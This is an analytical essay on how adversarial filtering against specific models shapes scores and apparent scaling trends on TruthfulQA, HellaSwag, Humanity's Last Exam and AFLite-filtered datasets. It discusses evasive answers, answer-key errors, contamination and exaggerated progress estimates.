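Many of the questions have an odd style, which might confuse a model regardless of the topic. To check, Lin and colleagues made matched controls by changing one to three words in a question so that it became ordinary trivia. "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies, and a question about uses for broomsticks became one about mops. GPT-3-175B had answered that fortune cookies came from China and that broomsticks can be used for flying, but it got both controls right. Across all the controls, truthfulness rose with size in every model family, and the largest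 GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models did well.

This makes it unlikely that larger models fail because of the form of the questions. It is weaker evidence about the filter, because the authors didn't choose the controls based on the model's errors. Suppose GPT-3-175B happened not to know about fortune cookies, and the filter kept the question for that reason. The model would still get the chocolate chip question right. A set of questions built entirely from one model's random gaps in knowledge could pass the same test, as long as the controls asked about something else.

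The paraphrases keep the subject and change the wording. Lin and colleagues generated them with another language model and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. GPT-3-175B gave the answer "three seconds" both when asked how long a goldfish's memory is and when asked how long a goldfish remembers something. Scores hardly changed overall, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. An automated judge graded these answers, but its grades had matched those of human graders on 90% to 96% of answers from models whose answers it wasn't trained on.

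If the filter had mostly collected errors that depended on exact wording, GPT-3-175B should have done better on the paraphrases. TruthfulQA also randomly sampled models' answers to 200 of the original questions, instead of taking the most likely answer each time, and larger models again did worse. This check is less reliable because random sampling produces more rambling and invented answers, which the judge tends to score near 0.5 even though they are usually false.

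A weakness that depends on the meaning of a question remains possible. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such weaknesses are harder to rule out, and some of their examples suggest what they might look like. When asked which albums are illegal in the US, GPT-J named two by the Beatles. Hardly anyone believes this, so the model is unlikely to have learned it as a common misconception. It seems more likely that the model answered as if the question's premise, that illegal albums exist, were true. When asked for EU countries with big oil reserves, GPT-J answered Norway, Russia and Saudi Arabia, none of which is in the EU. That looks like an ordinary mistake that more training might fix.

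A tendency to accept false assumptions would survive paraphrasing, since the new wording keeps the assumption. It would disappear in the controls if the edit removed the assumption. It could also get worse with size over some range, if small models give answers unrelated to the question and larger ones answer as if its assumption were true. All of the paper's results would look much the same under this explanation, but the false answers wouldn't be imitative in the paper's sense.

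Errors in the reference answers may also contribute to the decline. A filter tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Lin and colleagues asked a checker to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, and the checker disagreed with the key on 7. They suspect that about half of these were real disagreements and the rest were the checker's mistakes. If 3% to 4% of questions had a wrong key, and the largest GPT-3 model lost all of those points while the smallest lost none, these errors would explain at most a third of the decline. Their actual contribution is probably much smaller.

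### Why the unfiltered questions are not a random sample

The ideal comparison would use a random half of the original pool, set aside before the authors tested any questions on GPT-3-175B. The two halves would then differ only because of the filter and chance. The authors instead wrote TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions after learning which questions the model got wrong.

This matters most for weaknesses that follow a pattern. An author who notices that GPT-3-175B accepts false assumptions, or mixes up which laws apply in which state, can write another question of the same type without testing it. The unfiltered batch may therefore contain many questions that target the model's weaknesses, chosen by judgement instead of by a filter. If so, GPT-3-175B would score higher than 0.284 on a random sample of misconception questions, and an estimate based on the unfiltered questions would understate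 the effect of selection.

However, the authors' experience couldn't have helped them predict the model's random errors. A question that GPT-3-175B gets wrong only because of an unlucky sample or an isolated gap in its knowledge looks the same to an author as one it gets right. The unfiltered batch should therefore be largely free of selection for such errors, so it is still useful.

The batches may also differ for reasons unrelated to GPT-3-175B. The 350M model scored 0.378 on unfiltered questions and 0.288 on filtered ones, a difference of nearly three standard errors, although a filter based on a model 500 times larger shouldn't affect it much. The unfiltered questions, which were written later, may have been easier to answer vaguely or covered a different mix of topics. The difference makes GPT-3's decline from 350M look steeper on the unfiltered batch than it would if the 350M model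 had done equally well on both.

Anyone can repeat the comparison with other models, because the public copy of the dataset from Lin and colleagues labels every question "Adversarial" or "Non-Adversarial". The second label is a little misleading, because they describe the procedure that produced both batches as adversarial. "Non-Adversarial" means only that they didn't test the question on GPT-3-175B first.

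### Evasive answers count as true

Part of the decline comes from the scoring, not from either batch of questions. Lin and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that states nothing false. Under this definition, a model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would score 100%. "You smash a mirror" also gets full marks as an answer to what happens if you smash a mirror.

Small models give many answers of this sort. TruthfulQA also graded whether each answer was informative, meaning it helped with the question. About 73% of the 350M GPT-3 model's answers were informative, compared with 98% for the 175B model. Answers that were true but uninformative fell from about 23% to 2%, which is more than the overall fall in true answers. Answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%.

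The share of answers that were both true and informative also rose in the other families, from 10% to 18% across GPT-Neo/J, from 12% to 21% across GPT-2 and from 8% to 19% across UnifiedQA. None of the four families shows inverse scaling from its smallest to its largest model on this measure. The share fell by smaller amounts within two of them, from 19.3% at 1.3B to 18.2% at 175B in GPT-3, and from 21.9% at 2.7B to 18.1% at 6B in GPT-Neo/J. The filter may partly explain the GPT-3 decline, since it removed questions that the 175B model could answer well.

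At every size of GPT-3, about a fifth of the informative answers were true. The larger models weren't noticeably less accurate when they gave an informative answer, but they gave one more often, on questions designed so that most such answers would be false.

This doesn't make the headline result a mistake. The share of answers that were both false and informative rose from under 60% to nearly 80% as GPT-3 models got larger, and someone who relies on a model may be better off with "no comment" than with a confident falsehood. But the truth score fell mostly because the larger models gave fewer uninformative answers, rather than because they lost a useful ability that the smaller ones had.

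The multiple-choice version of the test removes the problem of evasive answers, because the models don't write their own answers. Lin and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to each true and false reference answer, and scored the model by the true answers' share of the total. Larger models still did worse, with GPT-J scoring 12 percentage points below the 125M model, and no model did significantly better than random guessing. The filter might still explain some of the decline with size, because the multiple-choice version uses the same 817 questions.

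## TruthfulQA on models released after it was built

In 2021, Lin and colleagues thought it unlikely that a GPT-3 or GPT-J five times larger would score dramatically higher on TruthfulQA. They expected the questions that targeted weaknesses other than imitation to add little to the score, and thought better prompts and fine-tuning were more promising than scaling. Later models score much higher, and the larger models do best in most families that researchers have tested since.

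This could mean that the filter caused the original decline, because newer models don't make quite the same mistakes as GPT-3-175B. But other changes could also raise scores. Developers have built larger models, changed their training text and fine-tuned them to answer truthfully. The questions have also been public since September 2021, so they may have ended up in training data.

### Small gains at first

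The early results came mostly from the multiple-choice version, which is easy to grade. Evaluators used MC1, the share of questions on which a model gives the single correct option the highest probability. Questions have between 2 and 13 options, and random guessing would score 22.6%.

By May 2022, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher had scored 27.3% on TruthfulQA. InstructGPT-175B, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had scored 28.5%, and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model fine-tuned on human preferences about 31%. GPT-Neo-125M had scored 26%. With 817 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so Gopher and InstructGPT weren't clearly better than GPT-Neo-125M, which is less than a thousandth of their size.

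GPT-3-175B is a poor baseline for measuring progress on TruthfulQA. The 2022 TruthfulQA update says the model was expected to do worse than others of similar size because it had been used to help filter the questions and answers.

Lin and colleagues still described a very slow return to positive scaling among the largest models. A straight line through InstructGPT's three scores reaches only 48% at 10^20 parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3, while humans score an estimated 95%. The researchers expected faster progress in practice and warned against drawing strong conclusions from three points. When InstructGPT wrote its own answers, only about 29% were both true and informative, and larger versions were not clearly better.

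### Gopher and Anthropic's models

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, gives MC1 scores for three model sizes in four setups.

| Setup | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA prompt, options not shown | 22.5% | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| DeepMind's prompt, options not shown | 20.4% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| DeepMind's prompt, options shown | 21.7% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| The same with ten worked examples | 22.0% | 22.9% | 43.7% |

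The largest model does best in every row. In the top row, which matches the original setup, the score rises 4.8 points, a little over two standard errors. DeepMind's researchers thought GPT-3-175B probably did poorly because of the filtering, but noted that the other original families had also declined. They suspected that Gopher's training text had let them see the benefits of scale, and conjectured that many of the families with declining scores would improve at larger sizes.

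Leaked questions can't easily explain Gopher's rise, since DeepMind assembled the training text about a year before TruthfulQA came out. The rise is also unlikely to come from Gopher escaping a filter aimed at GPT-3-175B, because Gopher-280B probably shares more of that model's errors than the much weaker 1.4B model does. If so, the filter flattened Gopher's curve. However, the curve starts at 1.4B parameters, where scores are close to guessing. GPT-Neo/J's decline began at 125 million parameters, and Gopher models that small might have shown a decline too.

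From 1.4B to 280B parameters, scores with DeepMind's prompt rise by 7.8 points when the prompt lists the answer options and 4.9 points when it doesn't. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a stronger effect on other tests, where listing the options tended to help Anthropic's large models and hurt its small ones. This difference can look like a sudden gain in ability at a certain size.

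Anthropic's models cover a wider range of sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. They were not used in the filtering. According to Lin and colleagues, the plain models repeated the decline seen in GPT-3, and according to the 2022 update, the match held at the smaller sizes. Like the GPT-J result, this is evidence that errors peculiar to GPT-3-175B were not the whole cause of the decline, but it is not evidence against weaknesses that the models share.

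Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe TruthfulQA as "constructed so that larger models would perform more poorly". This description covers both the filter and the choice of questions about popular misconceptions, where a decline would be a real effect of imitation. The researchers wrote a prompt of fourteen conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, then trained the models to behave as if they had always just read it, which slightly improved the largest models' scores. They wrote the prompt before TruthfulQA was available, so they couldn't have tailored it to the questions.

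Putting TruthfulQA examples in the prompt helped much more. Askell and colleagues concluded that the problem is not difficult to fix on its own. Gopher's results are similar. Ten examples added 14 points at 280B and almost nothing at the smaller sizes. The 280B model may already have been able to produce many of the true answers, and the examples may only have indicated that the questions called for them.

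A model released after TruthfulQA may have learned how the test works. One question asks which Western countries have shorter paid vacations than the US. Four of its five options accept that such countries exist, and the fifth says that Americans have the shortest vacations. A model that has learned to pick the option that rejects the premise can answer correctly without knowing anything about vacations. Lin and colleagues intended the test for models that had seen no examples from it, and suspected that the scores of models that had seen examples would overstate their truthfulness elsewhere.

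### LLaMA as a cleaner test

Several comparisons can help separate the possible causes of a rise. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning isolates the fine-tuning, and comparing two families at the same size removes the effect of size. To see the effect of scale, the cleanest comparison is between different sizes of base models from one family that played no part in the filtering. (A base model has only learned to predict text and has had no fine-tuning.)

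*LLaMA* (2023) provides such a comparison for four base models from Meta, with answers graded by automated judges. Its GPT-3 figures come from a separate OpenAI evaluation.

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31% | 19% |
| GPT-3 6B | 22% | 19% |
| GPT-3 175B | 28% | 25% |
| LLaMA 7B | 33% | 29% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47% | 41% |
| LLaMA 33B | 52% | 48% |
| LLaMA 65B | 57% | 53% |

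LLaMA's share of true answers rises by 24 points from 7B to 65B, about ten standard errors. Evasive answers don't explain the rise, because true but uninformative answers stay between 4% and 6% at every size. From 13B to 65B, a fivefold increase like the one Lin and colleagues had in mind for GPT-3, the gain is 10 points. The larger models probably also saw more text, since the 65B model took about 12 times the computing time of the 7B model but has only about 9 times the parameters.

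Some of this rise could still come from the filter, because LLaMA-7B might share many of GPT-3-175B's errors and LLaMA-65B might not make them. We can estimate a rough upper limit from the original results, where GPT-3-175B scored 14 points lower on filtered questions than on unfiltered ones, the largest gap for any model. If LLaMA-7B had a gap just as large and LLaMA-65B had none, the filter would account for about 7.5 points, less than a third of the rise, since filtered questions make up just over half of the test. The real contribution is probably smaller because the filter didn't target LLaMA.

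*LLaMA* reports only the combined score, so this is an estimate. Scoring the model's answers separately on the two batches would replace it with a measurement. If the filter caused much of the rise, the score on the filtered questions should rise more than the score on the rest, and the two should converge.

A comparison of two models with 13 billion parameters suggests that something besides size and the filter affects scores. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which surveys published scores, lists 21.8% true and informative answers for GPT-3-13B and 41% for LLaMA-13B. Even if the filter lowered GPT-3-13B's score by the full 7.5 points, LLaMA-13B would still lead by about 12. Differences in training text or amount of training are likely causes, though some of the gap may come from differences between the evaluations.

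Leaked questions are harder to rule out for LLaMA than for Gopher. *Inference-Time Intervention* states that, as far as its authors know, LLaMA's training set didn't contain TruthfulQA, and cites the model's poor scores as support. But scores could stay low after a partial leak, and they could still rise with model size if larger models memorize more of their training data. LLaMA may also have learned the answers without training on the test, since many of the reference answers come from Wikipedia, including its list of common misconceptions.

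The GPT-3 scores fall and then rise with model size. Lin and colleagues found 32%, 24% and 20% at roughly the same three sizes, so the two evaluations nearly agree on the smaller models but differ by about 8 points on GPT-3-175B. Automated grading alone doesn't explain the difference, since their automated judge gave that model 20.6%. A filter effect tied to the exact setup could explain it, but so could a change in the model version or the prompt.

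### Fine-tuning can outweigh size

Fine-tuning can change a model's score by more than scaling from LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-65B does. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) lists 47% true answers for LLaMA-13B and 84% for Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of it. But at 65B, a reproduction of Alpaca, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, scored 47%, 10 points below plain LLaMA.

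Training on human preferences can also raise or lower scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports a significant improvement in MC1 after such training, and suggests this may be because Anthropic had told its crowd workers that lying isn't helpful. *More RLHF, More Trust* (2024) found that preference training reduced multiple-choice accuracy by 25% on average across its models. Most of the loss came from an early stage in which the models learned to imitate example answers.

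Larger versions of some fine-tuned systems also differ from smaller ones in ways other than size. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to search the web before answering, and the share of true and informative answers rose with size, unlike in plain GPT-3. But the larger versions chose their final answer from more candidates, so model size alone doesn't explain the rise. A chart of developers' newest fine-tuned systems would therefore show progress, but we couldn't tell from it whether the original decline was real.

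### Results and scoring problems in 2025

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, tested twelve models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families on TruthfulQA in English and on professional translations into four other languages. In English, their automated judge rated 66.2% of answers from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as truthful, and 75.9% from the 70B version. They suggest that fine-tuning could explain why larger models did better in their tests but worse in those of Lin and colleagues. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that larger base models were more truthful than smaller ones.

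They also compare their results with a 2025 multilingual truthfulness test on which larger models had shown no advantage. They think this may be because that test used smaller models than theirs. If so, scores can still fall or stay flat across small model sizes even on newly written questions, and the range of sizes tested still matters.

Human graders checked each model's answers to 100 of the questions. In English, they rated 36% of the Llama-3-70B base model's answers as truthful, and 67% of its fine-tuned version's. The base model's score is almost the same as the 37% that GPT-3-350M got in 2021. But 98% of the Llama base model's answers were informative, so at least 34% were both truthful and informative, compared with 14% for GPT-3-350M. Truthfulness scores alone would not show this improvement.

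Evasive answers can make the same model's score differ between languages. In Spanish, the same Llama-3-70B base model was truthful 58% of the time, which appears to be a large improvement on English, but only 67% of its answers were informative. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that base models often declined to comment in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, which raised their truthfulness scores.

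Multiple-choice scores avoid this problem but have others. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that MC2, the probability-based score from the original test, agreed with human graders much less than their automated judge did. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) treats MC2 as more stable than MC1, because MC1 counts only the top option. If a model gives two options almost equal probability, a tiny change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Small differences in MC1, such as the early gains of Gopher and InstructGPT, are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

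The answer key can also go out of date. One question asks what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US, and the correct answer depends on current law. If the law changes, a newer model whose training data includes the change could lose a point for a correct answer.

Contamination is a bigger concern for newer models, which developers trained after TruthfulQA had become a standard test. According to *Inference-Time Intervention*, OpenAI didn't check for it when reporting GPT-4's score. The translations offer a partial check, because a model that had memorized only the English wording should do much worse in another language. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B scored 84.0% in English and 82.4% in Spanish, so it can't be relying on English wording alone. But a model might use an answer it memorized in one language to respond in another, and some developers had already published machine translations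 of the test.

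## HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam: filters followed by a steep rise

HellaSwag, a 2019 test of everyday common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert-level questions, were both filtered against some of the best models of their day, and scores on both have climbed steeply since. If filtering against a strong model usually made scores fall with model size, these tests should show declines like TruthfulQA's.

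### Why SWAG fell to BERT

HellaSwag is the successor to SWAG, the test of choosing the right ending for a scene. Zellers and colleagues generated SWAG's wrong endings with an LSTM, an older type of language model, and filtered them with four small classifiers combined. One used text length and predictability, one averaged the words' numerical representations, one scanned short runs of words, and one was given only the 100 most common words, with every other word replaced by its part of speech. They kept these models simple so that the filtering would remove only clues of style. The best system they tested on the finished items scored about 59%.

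BERT came out two months later. According to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, the larger version, BERT-Large, beat that system by 27.1 points and OpenAI's first GPT model by 8.3. BERT-Large therefore scored about 86% and GPT about 78%, compared with 88% for humans.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated what BERT had learned from SWAG. BERT normally scored 86.7%, and it still scored 74.8% when it saw only the four endings and not the start of the scene. Scrambling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that can pick the true ending from scrambled words, without knowing what happened before, is probably just recognising which text a machine wrote.

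They then repeated the filtering on the LSTM's endings, using BERT-Large as the filter. BERT-Large's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, because the LSTM rarely produced endings that BERT-Large could misclassify as human-written. With endings from GPT, accuracy dropped below 30%. Filtering removes only the clues that the filter detects, and it needs a generator that can produce endings without those clues. The sudden rise in accuracy on SWAG therefore came largely from clues that the small classifiers had missed.

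### How the HellaSwag loop works

HellaSwag used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the discriminator, the model that tries to tell real endings from machine-written ones.

1. They take the start of a scene from a video caption, or a passage from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The text that really came next is the right answer.
2. GPT, fine-tuned on the same kind of text, writes many wrong endings. Each caption starts with nine of these and each WikiHow passage with five.
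3. The researchers split the data at random and fine-tune a fresh copy of BERT-Large on 80% of it.
4. On the other 20%, they replace the wrong endings that BERT-Large spots easily with ones that fool it.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with a new split each time, until BERT-Large's accuracy stops falling.
6. Crowd workers see the true ending alongside five machine-written ones, and the researchers replace any machine-written ending that the workers find realistic.

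They kept the 25,000 captions and 45,000 WikiHow passages on which workers most reliably preferred the true ending. Each finished item has four options.

HellaSwag's filter mostly makes the wrong options harder, rather than removing questions as TruthfulQA's did. It also depends less on the chance errors of any single trained copy, because a wrong ending has to get past several newly trained copies of BERT-Large.

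The human checks undid part of the filtering's effect. Before them, BERT-Large scored 25.5% on the captions, but people scored only 60%, presumably because GPT had written many plausible endings. On the finished captions, people scored 94% and BERT-Large scored 51.7%. On WikiHow, BERT-Large rose only from 41.1% to 45.0%. Some of BERT-Large's gain may come from longer training, since the researchers' best setup trained for ten epochs on the finished dataset, compared with three during filtering.

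### Scores at release

| | All items | Captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| ESIM+ELMo (best original system on SWAG) | 33.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
| BERT-Base | 40.5% | 45.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT (generator) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| BERT-Large (discriminator) | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Humans | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

BERT-Large scored highest even though it was the filter model, which surprised the researchers. BERT-Base has about a third of its parameters and scored 6.8 points lower. On 10,000 items that gap is more than nine standard errors, so accuracy did not fall with size even between two models of the family that the filter targeted. Zellers and colleagues concluded that making the test hard for BERT had made it hard for every other model too.

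The filter did lower BERT-Large's own score, though. In a separate experiment with other discriminators, run on WikiHow passages without human checks, BERT-Large scored 63% when BERT-Base had done the filtering and about 41% when BERT-Large had. The passages came from the same source in both cases, so acting as the filter seems to have lowered BERT-Large's score by around 22 points. It presumably stayed ahead of BERT-Base on the finished test because most of the endings that fooled the larger model also fooled the smaller one.

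The results show one weak sign that filtering hurt a model similar to the filter model. BERT-Base and GPT are about the same size, and BERT-Base leads by 1.9 points on captions, but GPT leads by 2.8 on WikiHow, a gap of roughly three standard errors. Zellers and colleagues suggest that GPT's left-to-right processing may suit how-to articles. Filtering could also produce this pattern, because BERT-Base shares its design with the discriminator and so should be hurt more than GPT, especially on WikiHow, where the human checks changed least. GPT isn't a neutral comparison either, since it wrote the wrong endings, and nothing in the paper separates these explanations.

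### GPT-3 shows no decline

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested all eight sizes of GPT-3 on HellaSwag without fine-tuning, using either one or 20 worked examples in the prompt.

| GPT-3 model | One example | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| 350M | 42.9% | 43.1% |
| 760M | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| 1.3B | 53.5% | 54.9% |
| 2.7B | 61.9% | 62.9% |
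| 6.7B | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| 13B | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| 175B | 78.1% | 79.3% |

Scores rise at every step in both columns, and also when the model is given no examples. The smallest step is 3 points, about four standard errors with 10,042 questions. Leaked text can't explain much of this, because Brown and colleagues found overlaps with the training data in only 152 of the questions, and the largest model scored 79.2% on the others.

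HellaSwag therefore supports the claim that filtering lowers the filter model's score, but not the claim that it produces inverse scaling. GPT-3 models' scores fell with size on TruthfulQA but rose on HellaSwag, so these models don't get worse on every filtered test. The filter model's place in the range also differs between the two tests. BERT-Large, the filter model for HellaSwag, took more training compute than the smallest GPT-3 model and less than the second smallest, so it sits near the left end of the curve, where a lowered score can't make the trend slope downward.

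Adversarial filtering can mislead forecasters. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues plotted known models' HellaSwag accuracy against their estimated pretraining time and extended the line. They roughly estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, human-level performance would need 10^9 hours on one fast graphics card, which is over 100,000 years. The filter had lowered the score of BERT-Large, the best model in the plot, which made the line flatter and the forecast more pessimistic. A year later, GPT-3-175B scored 79.3%, using about 590 times BERT-Large's training compute, and the best fine-tuned system scored 85.6%. The filter is only one possible reason why progress had looked so slow, since the later models also differed in design and training text.

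### Six models screen an exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered a prize pool of $500,000. The questions cover subjects from category theory to hummingbird anatomy. Experts first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Human reviewers then reviewed the questions that passed, and the public exam has 2,500 questions.

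The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to review. If the other 57,000 attempts all failed because some model answered correctly, then at least one model succeeded on about 81% of attempts. Since there were at most six models, their average accuracy would have been at least 14%, and it could have been far higher if they tended to succeed on the same questions. These estimates are rough because experts could revise a question and try again, and may have abandoned some questions that passed.

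The screening models scored well below 14% on the finished exam. The table uses only the questions without images because two of the models can't read images.

| Model | Screened the questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
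| o3-mini | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. The screening models still got some questions right on a second try. The researchers chose not to remove those questions too, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with five or more options, so random guessing on those could score up to 4.8% on the full exam.

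In the closest pairs, the screening models score slightly lower than the models that took no part in screening. Grok 2 beats GPT-4o by 0.9 points and DeepSeek-R1 beats o1 by 0.7, both less than two standard errors on roughly 2,150 questions. The 5.6-point gap between o3-mini and o1 is far too large for chance, but it comes mostly from mathematics, where o3-mini leads by 18.6% to 7.4%, and physics, where it leads by 15.3% to 6.9%. In the humanities o1 leads by 8.8% to 5.2%, and in chemistry the two are about level.

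If the filter had lowered o1's scores in every subject, o3-mini should have led in every subject, unless it knows less than o1 outside mathematics and physics. It quite possibly does, but only scores on unfiltered questions of the same kind could confirm that. I think the comparison is consistent with a filter effect but is weak evidence for one.

### From 8% to 65%

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers information over several steps, against roughly 9% for o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These scores were on an earlier version with over 3,000 questions. That April, the organisers removed errors and questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard of one of the two organisations behind the test, reported that existing models scored similarly afterwards. Deep research could search the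 web, so its score may have fallen more than the others', and the jump to 26.6% may be slightly inflated.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising anyway. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and they were nearly right. The highest score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard of published results, with 64.7%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science. These figures come from more than one setup, and some systems may have used tools that others didn't have.

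Models may have less room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam than their scores suggest. In the organisers' final audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the reference answers. Not all of those answers are wrong, but the screening was more likely to keep questions with wrong reference answers, as TruthfulQA's filter would have been.

### Exaggerated improvement

Filtering lowers the filter model's score, which understates its gain over the previous model and overstates the next model's gain over it. In the three-model example, filtering on L turned the gain from S to L into a small drop. The same filter exaggerates the gain from L to X, because X beats L by 20 points on the whole pool and by 31.25 points on the items that L got wrong. An evaluator who has only L and X will report a gain more than 50% larger than the one on the whole pool.

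To estimate how much of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam comes from errors peculiar to the screening models, we can measure the rise from a model that didn't screen the questions. From o1, a screening model that scored 7.8%, to the top score of 64.7% is a rise of about 57 points. The rise is about 56 points from DeepSeek-R1 and 51 from o3-mini, neither of which screened the questions. Even if the filter caused the whole gap between o1 and o3-mini, errors peculiar to the screening models would account for only about a tenth of the rise.

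Difficulty shared by all the models of late 2024 probably matters more, and changing the starting model doesn't remove it. The filter kept questions that several strong models failed, so other models of that generation also started near zero. On the experts' unfiltered attempts they would have started higher, at 14% or more by the rough count above, and would have had less room to improve. The progress is real, since the newer models answer most of these questions. But a rise from 8% to 65% doesn't mean that models became eight times as knowledgeable, because the builders chose questions on which the first score would be low.

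TruthfulQA can show both distortions, since the filter that deepened GPT-3's decline also makes other models look better in comparison with GPT-3-175B. LLaMA-65B's share of true answers is 29 points higher than GPT-3-175B's, and the filter could account for about 7.5 of those points by the rough upper limit used earlier.

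## Experiments that change the filter model and keep the data fixed

SWAG and HellaSwag have different wrong endings as well as different filter models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the filter model. Phang and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the same finished datasets separately with each of 18 models, then testing all 18 models on every filtered version. Apart from chance, only the choice of filter model can explain a difference between two versions of a dataset.

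### How AFLite picks items

They used a variant of AFLite, or lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common-sense reasoning, introduced the method, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out the theory behind it and tried it on more datasets. TruthfulQA's filter checked the filter model's own answers, but AFLite uses the model only to turn each item into a list of numbers, called a representation. It then removes items whose labels are easy to predict from those numbers:

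1. Fine-tune the filter model on a small part of the data, such as 10%, and set that part aside.
2. Run the model on every other item and record the numbers in its last layer before the output.
3. Split the items at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with many different splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
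5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores are above a threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Each score averages over many classifiers, so one unlucky prediction rarely decides whether an item stays. The surviving items should reflect consistent weaknesses of the filter model, or difficulty that all models share, more than chance errors.

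Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training and test items together, so changing the filter model also changed the tested models' training data. Phang and colleagues trained the linear classifiers only on training items, then used them to filter a separate evaluation set. They tested models trained on the full training data, using separate copies from those that supplied the representations. They reused no earlier answers, so a penalty for the filter model could appear only if it carried over to a separate copy.

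### Scores squeezed into a narrow band

Two of the four datasets, MNLI and the older SNLI, are the same kind of test, each with three possible labels. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The 18 models include BERT, RoBERTa and several of their successors, and the largest has about 1.5 billion parameters. Phang and colleagues used 64 splits per round and a threshold of 75% correct predictions. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation items.

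Stronger filter models generally produced lower scores for all the tested models. Before filtering, accuracy on MNLI ranged from 60.2% to 90.8%. After filtering with the strongest model, DeBERTa v3 large, no model scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). With strong filters, scores on both MNLI and SNLI fell to between about 35% and 45%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA mostly stayed far above chance.

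Rankings are unreliable in such a narrow band. If 18 models are spread evenly over 10 points, neighbours differ by about 0.6 points, or six items in a set of 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two models would be up to 2.2 points, or nearly four places in the ranking. On MNLI and SNLI, Phang and colleagues found that the order of the models changed a great deal with the choice of filter. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

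For scaling trends, the narrower gap between models matters more than the changes in their ranking. On MNLI, the gap between the best and worst models was 30.6 points before filtering and at most about 10 points afterwards. On three of the datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the filter model got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may rely on simple heuristics. If so, a weak filter model would keep the items that break those heuristics, and other weak models would get them wrong too. A strong filter model would remove many of these items. This fits the earlier argument that a filter lowers the scaling curve near the filter model.

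Some of the flattening may come from disputed labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the majority label counted as correct. On average, 88.5% of the labels for an MNLI item agreed with the majority before filtering, compared with 87.2% after filtering with the weakest model and 73.2% after filtering with the strongest. Items with low agreement may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a strong model has little advantage on the ambiguous or mislabelled ones.

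### The penalty for sharing a pretrained base

To look for bias against the filter model, Phang and colleagues ranked all the models on each full evaluation set, then checked each model's rank after applying a filter based on the same pretrained model. No model ever rose in rank, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

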